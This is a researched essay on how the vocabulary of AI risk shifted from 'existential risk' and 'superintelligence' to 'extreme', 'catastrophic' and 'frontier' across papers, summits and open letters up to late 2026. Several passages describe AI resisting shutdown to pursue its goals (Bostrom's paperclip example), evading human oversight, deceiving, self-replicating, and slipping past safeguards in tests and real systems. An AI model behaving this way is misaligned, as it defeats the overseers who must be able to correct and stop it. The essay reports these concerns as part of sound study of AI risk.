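# The changing vocabulary of AI risk: existential, extreme, catastrophic and frontier

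## What "existential risk" and "superintelligence" meant before 2021

Existential risk is the risk of a disaster that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the phrase that meaning in 2002, and over the next two decades it became a standard name for the worst outcomes people feared from artificial intelligence (AI). "Superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human, was the usual name for the AI they feared. From about 2021 other terms spread, and many research papers, company policies and laws now use "extreme risk", "catastrophic risk" and "frontier AI", though some writers have kept the older terms or gone back to them. The newer terms don't mean the same as the older ones, so two people can agree that AI poses a "catastrophic risk" when only one of them has human extinction in mind.

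### Existential risk

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined existential risks as those that are both global and "terminal", where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition came from sorting risks into six categories, according to whether they affect one person, a local group or the whole world, and whether the harm is "endurable" or terminal. Victims can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it, while a terminal harm kills them or cripples their lives beyond repair. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, so it is not an existential risk.

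The words after "or" make this idea much broader than extinction. Bostrom sorted existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and only a bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into what he called posthumanity, a successor civilisation with far greater powers. In a shriek, some kind of posthumanity arrives but achieves only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. A whimper is a slow, irreversible loss of the things people value.

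A disaster can be existential even if billions of people survive it. If a Nazi-style regime conquered the Earth and collapsed after ten years, that would be horrible, but Bostrom classed it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. Now imagine the same regime with surveillance or mind-control technology good enough to defeat every revolt forever. The first ten years might be identical, with the same number of dead, but this disaster would be existential because humanity would never recover and would lose everything it might have done afterwards.

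Bostrom later tightened the wording in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic destruction ...". He included "premature" because physics makes humanity's end inevitable, and he counted a very late end, after people had made good use of their time, as a success. He included "desirable" because power and wealth are not enough. In his example, machines without consciousness replace human beings and build a rich, capable civilisation that nobody is there to enjoy.

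The 2013 paper also replaced the four colourful names with plainer ones: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. All four are defined in relation to "technological maturity", which is roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Respectively, humanity dies out before reaching it, survives without ever reaching it, reaches it in a hopelessly flawed way, or reaches it successfully and then loses everything. Bostrom admitted that most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction. He also admitted that nobody can identify a flawed realisation without a view about what is worth having, which makes existential risk "in part an evaluative notion".

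Bostrom put such different outcomes under one name because of how much they would all destroy. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He saw a much bigger one between the two wars, since the survivors of the first could have a billion years of history ahead of them. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, and a life lasts about a century, the future could hold 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Cutting the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>), a change too small for anyone to measure, is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

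Under this definition, whether a risk is existential does not depend on the death toll as such. A war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt, but a stable world regime that blocked all further technical progress would, even if it killed nobody.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, which brought the term to a wide readership, shortened the definition to risks that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This wording covers extinction without naming it. Ord sorted the possible losses into a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation survives in some terrible form with no way out. He excluded new dark ages, for humanity or for nature, unless they were permanent. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post on an online forum, quotes him as saying that his focus on humanity "is not supposed to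 exclude" other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*.

### Global catastrophic risk

Writers also used the term "global catastrophic risk" for disasters on a more familiar scale. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008) brought together 25 experts on dangers with the potential to "wreak death and destruction on a global scale", from asteroids and plagues to nuclear war and general AI. According to Baum's (2009) review, the editors had in mind events that cause at least roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

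By that measure the twentieth century had several global catastrophes, including the world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918, but none came close to being existential. The broader term has a practical advantage because historians and statisticians can study real cases, whereas humanity has never had an existential catastrophe.

Existential risks are usually treated as the worst subset of global catastrophic risks. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes them this way but criticises the line between the two as hazy. Some researchers set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the death of a tenth of humanity, which is about eighty times the 2008 figure. Nobody can say with much confidence which large disasters humanity would recover from. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity might do lasting damage that humanity could recover from, or it might start a chain of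 wars and collapses that made recovery impossible, and the difference may not show for generations. Some existential risks also fit awkwardly within the larger category, since a painless, permanent stagnation is existential in Bostrom's sense but would not obviously meet any threshold based on deaths.

### Superintelligence and the other names for advanced AI

"Existential risk" refers to the size of a loss and need not involve computers. Bostrom's 2002 list included comets and engineered viruses. "Superintelligence" describes a machine, and its history is older. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design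 a better one, which could do the same. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human ability far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and deliberately left open how anyone would build it. The comparison is with the best humans, so a machine as good as an ordinary office worker would fall far short. A program that beats every chess player but can do nothing else would not qualify either, because the definition covers practically every field.

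Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) collected a decade of arguments about why a superintelligent machine might be dangerous. Burden and colleagues credit it with bringing the worry to a wide public, helped by praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. The argument rests on two claims. The first, the "orthogonality thesis", is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a very clever machine need not have wise or kind aims. The second, "instrumental convergence", is that machines with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same things along the way, such as more resources and protection from anyone who might switch them off. Bostrom's well-known example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the planet into a paperclip factory and resists interference because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

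Bostrom's 2002 paper had already used the two terms together, listing a badly programmed superintelligence under two kinds of existential risk. It was a "bang" because it might kill everyone, and a "shriek" because it might take over and impose its mistaken goals on a future in which someone is still alive. "Existential risk from superintelligence" could therefore mean either. Not everyone who worried about humanity's survival took superintelligence seriously. In *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, the best-known writers predicting runaway machine intelligence, at or beyond "the visionary fringe".

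Three more names for AI systems need a definition here:

- A *foundation model* is a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, either through further training or through instructions in its input.
- *General-purpose AI* is AI that can perform a wide range of tasks, whether or not it is among the most capable.
- *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that humans can.

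The third is the loosest. Maas (2023), in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, found that writers used "AGI", "strong AI" and "human-level AI" inconsistently and often interchangeably. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, since a machine could match people at everything without greatly exceeding them. Maas considered "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI" more useful terms for policy in many contexts, because examples already existed, whereas many readers regarded "AGI" and "superintelligence" as speculation. But the older terms were more familiar, and several leading companies professed to be building AGI. Maas argued that using the companies' own word lets the public hold them to that goal.

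### Disputes over "existential"

Many people who used the term never adopted Bostrom's meaning. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, observes that writers more often meant human extinction. It cites the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which defined an existential risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species". The word "existential" also suggests this meaning to readers who haven't seen the term before. Confusion between the two meanings has caused errors. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp note that journalists repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although it also includes collapse and dystopia.

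Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, deliberately chose the narrower meaning. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post about a podcast interview with him, gives his reason: people can argue endlessly about which futures are as bad as extinction, but they will mostly agree on what extinction is. In the interview, Critch applied the same reasoning to "alignment", the effort to make AI do what people want. He argued that once there are many people and many AI systems, some people grow rich while others grow poor, and whether the systems are "aligned" becomes a political dispute. People can ask whether AI led to human extinction "without having that debate". He also remarked that "AI safety" had served as a euphemism for preventing extinction.

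Even extinction has hard cases. The blogger wonders whether humanity would be extinct if everybody had replaced themselves with a digital copy of their own mind. But this is one unusual case, while Bostrom's meaning has disputed cases throughout. Critch's choice does leave permanent dictatorship and similar outcomes in need of another name. He offered "societal-scale risk", but its meaning was not quite settled. The blogger took it to mean the terrible outcomes other than extinction, while Critch's own phrase in the interview, "societal scale risk, including existential risk", covers both.

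In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves instead tries to make the broad meaning exact. She regards Bostrom's 2013 definition and Ord's as "essentially equivalent", and sees the real differences as those between definitions based on extinction, on lost value and on lost potential. She rejects extinction as too narrow to cover what worries people in the field. Her examples include a nuclear war that leaves a small population permanently at subsistence level, and a change in climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can feed but doesn't make extinction more likely.

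"Potential" has its own trouble. One might take it to mean the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this with a world dictatorship that has a 1 per cent chance of falling and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The best possible future is still possible, if unlikely, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential and nothing existential has happened, which seems plainly wrong. She therefore prefers to work with expected value, the average of how good each possible future would be, weighted by its probability. An event *C* is then an existential catastrophe if

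*E*(future) − *E*(future if *C*) > *α* × [*E*(future) − *E*(future if *X*)]

where *X* is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity and *α* is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but would accept 50. To see how it works, let the expected future be worth 100 and extinction 0, and suppose that life under a lasting dictatorship is worth close to nothing. After the takeover there is a 1 per cent chance of getting the 100 back, so the expected value is about 1. The loss is 99, which is above 90, and the takeover counts.

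The formula needs two changes. If only the inner circle knows that the dictatorship is unbreakable, everyone else's estimate of the future's value will drop sharply when they find out, and a careless reader of the formula would count the discovery itself as a catastrophe. Greaves avoids this by considering what an event would cause and ignoring what it would reveal. Second, a sadist who created an astronomical number of people this century, tortured them all and then died could destroy as much value as extinction would, yet life might be back to normal by 2200. To exclude such cases, she requires the loss to be permanent, so her final definition is "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

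The formula is more precise, but it does not resolve Critch's worry, because applying it requires judging how good different futures would be, and people disagree about that. They disagree even about the benchmark, early extinction. Greaves points out that some ethical theories do not clearly treat it as an enormous loss, particularly those that give little or no weight to people who will never exist. She also has some sympathy for the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for disasters in which everyone goes on existing, and keeps the word mainly for continuity.

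Cremer and Kemp turn that disagreement into an objection to the whole tradition. They argue that the standard definitions assume that more happy lives are always better, that humans should become something greater than human, and that the far future outweighs the present. Their best evidence is how Bostrom's own scheme classifies a future in which humanity lives fairly and sustainably on Earth for a billion years without major technical progress. Under the 2013 definition, that is permanent stagnation, and so an existential catastrophe in the same class as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would accept this, and they seem right. Bostrom's arithmetic is also broadly consequentialist, and they note that in one survey fewer than a quarter of philosophers called themselves consequentialists.

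Bostrom had partly anticipated the charge in 2013, when he argued that one can care about humanity's future without such arithmetic, for instance as a project shared across generations or an inheritance the living have a duty to pass on. Cremer and Kemp reply that these are reasons to prevent extinction, but not to mourn the trillions of people who might have lived in space. The reply seems right, but it is a stronger objection to Bostrom's list of outcomes than to Ord's shorter definition, which leaves the reader to decide what "potential" means. Cremer and Kemp distrust that open definition too. Ord's closing chapter dwells on humanity's spread through space, and they would rather an author state such values explicitly than leave them implicit in an abstract noun.

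Their remedy is to study how catastrophes and extinction might come about separately from the question of which futures are good. This is close to Critch's position, though they start from politics and he starts from a computer scientist's preference for exact terms. People with different values can most easily work together on the extinction part of "existential risk". But focusing on extinction leaves out the unbreakable dictatorship, which many people with no interest in space colonies would also want to prevent.

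The dispute over definitions matters in practice because people use them for different purposes. Maas, whose review collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, separates three. Researchers who want to build AI need terms that mark out their field and its goals. Those who want to study its effects on society need terms that include the people and institutions around the machine. Regulators need a term that identifies which systems a rule covers, preferably before anyone has built them. A term that suits one purpose can fail badly at another, and a poorly chosen term in a law is slow to correct. American export controls of the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, and officials had to raise the figure six times in a decade as ordinary computers exceeded it. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed one that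 would travel through space without technically entering orbit. Courts in many countries also read legal terms in their ordinary sense, so a judge may understand "frontier AI" differently from the people who coined it.

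## Which words official documents and open letters have used since 2021

### "Extreme risks" in Britain

In 2021 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, was studying how well the government prepared for disasters. Its first question to witnesses was "What do you understand the term 'extreme risk' to mean?" In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues replied that they used "extreme risks" to cover both global catastrophic risks and existential risks.

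They kept both older terms and defined them before introducing the umbrella term, using Bostrom's 2013 wording for "existential". They grouped the two because such disasters are complex and have few or no precedents, which makes them harder for officials to assess than floods, earthquakes or terrorist attacks. In this exchange the committee had used the umbrella term first, and a centre with "existential risk" in its name was answering in the committee's vocabulary.

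The umbrella term had a vague lower limit. Avin and colleagues gave both of the usual thresholds for a global catastrophe, the deaths of a tenth of humanity and the deaths of 10 million people. They also wrote that nobody alive had experienced a disaster on this scale, and gave the Black Death as a precedent. Their claim about people alive today is true for the higher threshold but not for the lower one, because the Second World War killed far more than 10 million people.

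In *Three lines of defence*, his evidence to the same inquiry, Ord used the new term, "extreme risk", for a hazard such as a pandemic or a badly designed AI, and the old one, "existential catastrophe", for what such a hazard might lead to. He proposed a Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks, a National Extreme Risks Institute and eight new units inside government departments, one of them for AI, at a total cost of £8.26 million a year. To justify the spending, he repeated his estimate of roughly a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, and a table in an annex put the chance from unaligned AI at one in ten.

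A few months later, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), written for much the same readers, urged the government to prepare for "extreme risks" while the memory of Covid-19 was fresh. Its executive summary never mentions existential risk. It warns of a future event that would "devastate lives and economies on a global scale", which most readers in June 2021 would probably have pictured as a worse pandemic. The Lords committee also used the term, calling its final report *Preparing for Extreme Risks*.

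AI was one of several hazards in these texts. Two years later, AI researchers, including some contributors to *Future Proof*, began using "extreme risks" for the dangers of particular AI models.

### "Extinction" and "frontier" in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible.

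The statement uses "extinction" rather than "existential". Andrew Critch had recommended this narrower word, and "societal-scale risk" was also his phrase. The word "other" makes extinction one of the societal-scale risks, as it was in Critch's usage. The statement refers to the machines only as "AI" and does not use the word "superintelligence".

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a "Foundation Model Taskforce", which it had renamed the "Frontier AI Taskforce" by September. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the phrase, quotes the government's explanation that the new name was meant "to reflect the focus on 'Frontier AI'". The government defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to "severely threaten public safety and global security". It took this definition almost word for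 word from a July article by Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Future Proof*, and two colleagues.

Under the September definition, a model counts as frontier AI partly because of the damage it might do, whereas a foundation model may be harmless. Someone who uses "frontier AI" in this sense has therefore already mentioned a severe threat, even without adding a word such as "catastrophic".

Britain then invited other governments to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Six days before it opened, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech in which he quoted the extinction statement and said humanity might completely lose control of AI through what some people call superintelligence. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union agreed on 1 November uses neither "extinction" nor "superintelligence". Its strongest phrase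 is "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It states that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

Sunak's speech and the declaration plausibly differ because Sunak could choose his own words, while the declaration needed the agreement of China, the United States and more than two dozen other governments. It also had to make room for concerns such as fairness, privacy and human rights. The text alone isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

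### The summits in Seoul and Paris, and the renamed institutes

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the usual adjective was "severe". Ministers described severe risks from frontier AI that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would become "intolerable" unless the companies reduced them.

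Two weeks later a group of current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter asking employers not to punish staff who raise concerns. The signatories said they had worked at "frontier AI companies", then listed the "serious risks" of the technology, from deeper inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They used the newer word, "frontier", for their employers and the older one, "extinction", for the worst outcome, and gave no sign that they saw the two as competing terms.

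The tone changed when the summit moved to Paris in February 2025. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article from the British defence think-tank RUSI, delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Organisations that wanted to present work on security threats or company safety plans had to hire hotel rooms elsewhere in the city. RUSI adds that speakers also said little about the present harms of AI.

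Britain's taskforce changed its name again in November 2023, to the AI Safety Institute, after about two months with "frontier" in its title. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The American government had set up its own AI Safety Institute within the national standards agency. In June 2025 it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

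The network linking such institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Governments removed "safety" from these names. None of the names ever included "existential" or "extinction", so the changes aren't evidence that governments abandoned those words. Critch had remarked that "AI safety" was a euphemism for preventing extinction. If so, the American institute and the network no longer use even the euphemism in their names, although the British institute still studies the possibility that people lose control of AI.

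### The International AI Safety Reports

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review of AI's capabilities and risks. Bengio chaired it, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*. A second followed in February 2026, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Both editions use the term "general-purpose AI", which describes what the systems can do without implying that they are dangerous.

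In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) called the dangers "emerging risks", which they defined as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". They adopted the phrase when they narrowed the subject. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition left these to other bodies, including a new United Nations (UN) scientific panel.

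The definition concerns where a risk comes from and sets no minimum amount of harm. The review therefore covers scams and faked intimate images as well as biological weapons and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues wrote that some emerging risks are already causing documented harm, while others are uncertain but "could be severe if they materialise". Replacing "existential risk" with "emerging risk" would change a sentence's meaning, since a wave of AI-written fraud is an emerging risk but far from an existential one.

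The 2026 edition uses "systemic risk" as the heading for effects spread across society, with chapters on jobs and on human autonomy. In European Union law, the term refers to large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. These can include the accidents and attacks that the review puts under other headings.

Bengio had signed the extinction statement in 2023. The review carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, its writers or the governments behind it, so its vocabulary is poor evidence of what any of them fears.

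### "Superintelligence" in the appeals of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 300 prominent figures backed an open letter, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree on international limits to prevent "unacceptable AI risks". The call warns that AI could soon "far surpass human capabilities", which is roughly what "superintelligence" means, though the warning doesn't use that word. The dangers it lists range from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, so "unacceptable" refers more to what people should tolerate than to a particular number of deaths.

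The next month the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI, published a statement whose main term was "superintelligence". The signatories called for a prohibition on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this would be safe and controllable. They described superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and noted that building it was the stated goal of leading companies. Their list of concerns began with people losing their economic role and their freedom, and ended with "potential human extinction".

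This was a return to the older word for the machine. The demand needed a name for what it would prohibit, and "AI" would have been far too broad. The order of concerns also differs from the 2023 statement, which was solely about extinction. In the newer text, extinction comes last, after harms that would worry someone who finds it far-fetched.

A wider coalition repeated the demand in March 2026. Future of Life Institute's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) announced principles backed by conservative, progressive and civil society groups. The declaration would prohibit superintelligence under almost the same two conditions, and Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* presents it for the public to sign. Its opening describes a "race to replace" people in their jobs, in positions of authority and as companions. The opening also lists dangers to social stability,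 national security, prosperity, civil liberties, democracy, childhood, family and faith. The declaration presents superintelligence as something that could take over from people, whether or not it kills them.

Campaigners have also taken up "frontier". The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports an appeal to halt "frontier AI", a phrase the British government had used for its taskforce.

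### From "Pacing the Frontier" to the Paris Call

The best-known letter of 2026 has the newer word, "frontier", in its title. Employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had also signed it and that they wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes the request for an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

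Here "frontier" means the leading edge of a field of research, and in particular the point where AI begins to do AI research. The letter opens mildly, saying that AI could bring a "dramatically better future" but that this "is not guaranteed". Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent supporter, was much blunter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter post that reprinted and endorsed the letter. He wrote that the letter had raised his hope that "we will manage to not die".

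The UN has used both "catastrophic" and "existential" to describe AI risk. In June, its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, an article from UNRIC, a UN information service. On 16 September, Secretary-General António Guterres went further, listing "runaway artificial intelligence" among "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality, as the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports in *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

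Guterres was using "existential" as politicians often do, for a threat of the greatest importance. Inequality does not threaten to wipe out humanity, and it would meet Bostrom's definition only if it permanently ruined humanity's prospects. Guterres's remark shows that the word was still in use at the top of the UN, but not in its technical sense.

Five days later 22 leaders issued a joint appeal that did not use the word. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text, which representatives of 20 countries and the European Commission signed. They warned of "serious risks to safety and security" from frontier AI models, and mentioned AI systems that had recently got around safeguards in tests and broken into real computer systems. They used no stronger adjective for the danger than "serious", but their requests were far-reaching. They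 wanted mandatory testing before release, and suggested that UN members explore a new international institution to bring states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

On the Finnish president's website, the English title uses the word "frontier", while the Finnish title refers to "the most advanced" AI models and the Swedish title to "advanced" models. The Finnish and Swedish titles convey capability but leave out the frontier metaphor.

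Three days after the appeal, the Future of Life Institute responded to the week's events at the UN in stronger terms. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, wrote of "catastrophic risks" from "uncontrollable AI systems", under a headline about world leaders calling to rein in the "superintelligence race". The leaders' appeal referred to "serious risks" from "frontier models" and used neither "catastrophic" nor "superintelligence". Aguirre was also responding to speeches, so this isn't a misquotation, but it shows how easily the wording becomes stronger when one group responds to another.

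In November President Macron of France hosted a second Paris meeting. The Élysée published its version of the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' version, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating "frontier models". They named misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as "model misalignment, including loss of control". The text also mentions "systemic risks", "large-scale damages" and "serious harm", but it does not use the words "existential", "catastrophic" or "extinction".

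Twenty-one months earlier, delegates in the same city had heard existential risk dismissed as science fiction. By November 2026, loss of control of an AI system was a matter for official cooperation. Many people think an existential catastrophe would begin this way. The signatories accepted loss of control as a real concern but did not say how many people it might kill.

Guterres renewed his appeal at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, when he asked governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also asked for a shared understanding of emerging risks and for independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems. The next day he called for common baselines for frontier AI systems at the Security Council, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set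 up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither report puts these phrases in quotation marks, so they may be the reporters' own, and they don't establish that he had stopped using "existential" since September.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), also from November 2026, brings back the older term "existential". The three led the study for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, with contributors from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, universities and several foreign organisations. The study looks official but does not represent any government's position. Its glossary has a single entry for "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", which covers dangers whose effects would spread widely and be "difficult to reverse", and which might threaten humanity's "long-term survival and development".

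"Survival and development" recalls Bostrom's definition, but "difficult to reverse" is much weaker than "permanent", so a disaster from which humanity recovered after a century of effort would qualify. Qiao and colleagues also identify the category partly by its causes, mainly loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They judge that people do not yet understand what would trigger such disasters, and they treat crime, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing. The Cambridge researchers of 2021 defined the two older categories separately and then put them under one heading, whereas this glossary merges them in the definition itself.

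### Whether the newer words replaced the older ones

The table sets out the main texts in order. Quotation marks show their own wording.

| Date | Document | Intended audience | Word for the danger | Word for the systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Avin and colleagues, evidence to the House of Lords | Parliament | "extreme risks", covering global catastrophic and existential risks | "artificial intelligence", as one hazard among several |
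| 2021 | Ord, evidence to the House of Lords | Parliament | "extreme risks" and "existential catastrophe" | "unaligned artificial intelligence" |
| June 2021 | Ord and colleagues, *Future Proof* | British government | "extreme risks" | none in the summary |
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction | Public and policymakers | "extinction" | "AI" |
| September 2023 | Renaming of the British taskforce | Public | "severely threaten public safety and global security" | "frontier AI" |
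| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "frontier" AI |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Companies and governments | "severe risks" | "frontier AI" |
| June 2024 | *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | AI companies | "serious risks" and "human extinction" | "autonomous AI systems" |
| January 2025 | *International AI Safety Report*, first edition | Policymakers | risks of many kinds | "general-purpose AI" |
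| September 2025 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Governments | "unacceptable AI risks" | "AI" |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | Public and governments | a list ending in "human extinction" | "superintelligence" |
| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues, second edition of the review | Policymakers | "emerging risks" | "general-purpose AI" |
| March 2026 | Pro-human declaration, on the site of Stop the Race to Replace Humans | Public, companies and governments | "race to replace" | "superintelligence" and "powerful AI systems" |
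| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier", as quoted by MLex | American government | a good outcome "is not guaranteed" (opening lines) | "the frontier of automated AI development" |
| September 2026 | Leaders' appeal, published by the President of the Republic of Finland | Companies and governments | "serious risks to safety and security" | "frontier AI models" |
| November 2026 | Paris Call, published by the Government of the Netherlands | Governments and companies | "loss of control", "systemic risks" and "serious harm" | "frontier models" |
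| November 2026 | Guterres in Barbados, reported by Xinhua | UN member states | emerging risks | powerful AI systems |
| November 2026 | Qiao and colleagues | Governments, companies and researchers | "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" | "frontier AI" |

These are selected and mostly famous documents, so they show which words people used in prominent places, but not how common each word was in all the papers, news stories and speeches of the period. In October 2023 the blog Making Science Public searched Scopus, a database of academic articles, and found nine results for "frontier AI" and three for "frontier artificial intelligence". The earliest article in each set dated from 2019 and came from researchers in China, who were writing about medicine and finance. The blog also found the phrase in newspapers from about 2018, again with several Chinese sources, and with no particular suggestion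 of danger. The phrase is therefore older than its British definition, but it was still rare in academic writing when the Bletchley summit made it official.

Larger counts would need to exclude irrelevant uses of these words. The newspaper search produced hundreds of irrelevant results because journalists had called AI the "next frontier" or the "final frontier". Searches for "catastrophic" and "extreme" would produce even more, since people use both words about weather, injuries and football results. A count of "existential" would include Guterres's remark about inequality.

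Judging by these documents, the newer words came into use alongside the older ones. "Extinction" appears in appeals from 2023, 2024 and 2025, "superintelligence" in 2025 and 2026, and "existential" in two texts from the autumn of 2026. Several documents use an old word and a new one together, and Ord did so in a single paragraph in 2021.

The vocabulary differs more between kinds of document than between years. Texts that many governments had to agree on, from Bletchley to the Paris Call, use "frontier" for the systems and words such as "serious", "severe" or at most "catastrophic" for the harm. This wasn't a replacement, because these governments had no earlier joint declarations about existential risk from AI to revise. Individuals and campaign groups mention extinction or superintelligence much more readily in their appeals, though "Pacing the Frontier" shows that employees writing to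 a government may choose the official vocabulary too. *Future Proof* comes closest to a replacement. Ord had written a book about existential risk the year before, but the summary he and his co-authors addressed to ministers used only "extreme" for the risks.

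## The case for "extreme", "catastrophic" and "frontier" as working terms for policy

Much of this official vocabulary came from research papers, including four that appeared between May and October 2023. The authors needed names for what they were studying, and they explained their choices in remarks on scope, in footnotes and in appendices. Together, their reasons make a serious case that "extreme", "catastrophic" and "frontier" are better terms than "existential" and "superintelligence" for people who have to test a model or draft a rule.

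### Extreme risks

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed a new kind of test for general-purpose AI models. Developers already checked their models for bias, falsehoods, toxic language and copied text. The 21 authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes, wanted developers to also check whether a model could help someone cause a disaster or might cause one itself. They called the risks of such disasters "extreme" and defined them by the scale of the harm.

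"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines a risk as extreme if the harm would be very large even for a widely used model. Harm can be judged by the amount of damage, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental losses. It can also be judged by the disruption to society and politics, such as a war between states, a significant decline in the quality of public debate, or "the widespread disempowerment of publics, governments, and other human-led organisations".

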